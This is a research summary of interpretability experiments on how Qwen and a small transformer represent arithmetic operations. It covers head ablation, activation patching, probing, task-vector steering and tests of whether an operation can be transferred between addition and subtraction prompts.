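Ablating five selected heads in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer on clock times by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486. For the most important of these heads, restoring the activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. Probes could also read the type of task from the selected heads. These results suggest that the most important head helps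 the model work out which operation to perform.

Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The copied activation made several possible answers more likely, so it carried something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

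This head is in the model's first layer, where attention can use only the token vectors and their positions. It may help later layers recognise the operation, but it is unlikely to contain the operation in a finished form. However, this head isn't the only evidence for the result. Eight heads or sets of heads in the main comparison passed the first three tests, with at least 70% of the damage repaired at the prompt's tokens, and none passed the fourth. In three cases the effect was as broad as in the control. In the other five, the change in the original operation's answer ranged from −0.21 to 0.001.

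A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke checked this by adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. The second case is closer to the main experiment, so the method may be unable to override an explicit instruction in these models even if a component carries an operation.

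A small transformer trained on addition and subtraction gave a clearer positive result, but only in one of three training runs. In that run, the intervention raised the rate at which the model switched operations from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs didn't develop a compact representation of the operation, so there was nothing to transfer. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

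Another experiment is closer to ablating a probe direction because it uses a direction in the residual stream. In Qwen, Quirke fitted the direction that separates addition from subtraction in expressions such as (a + b) × c. The operation was easy to read from the activations, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. In the attempts one way, the added vector hardly affected the output, so that null result is weaker. Quirke also had no direction known to switch the operation, so the experiment doesn't show whether any intervention at this layer can do so. The experiment didn't ablate the direction, so the model may still need the information it carries.
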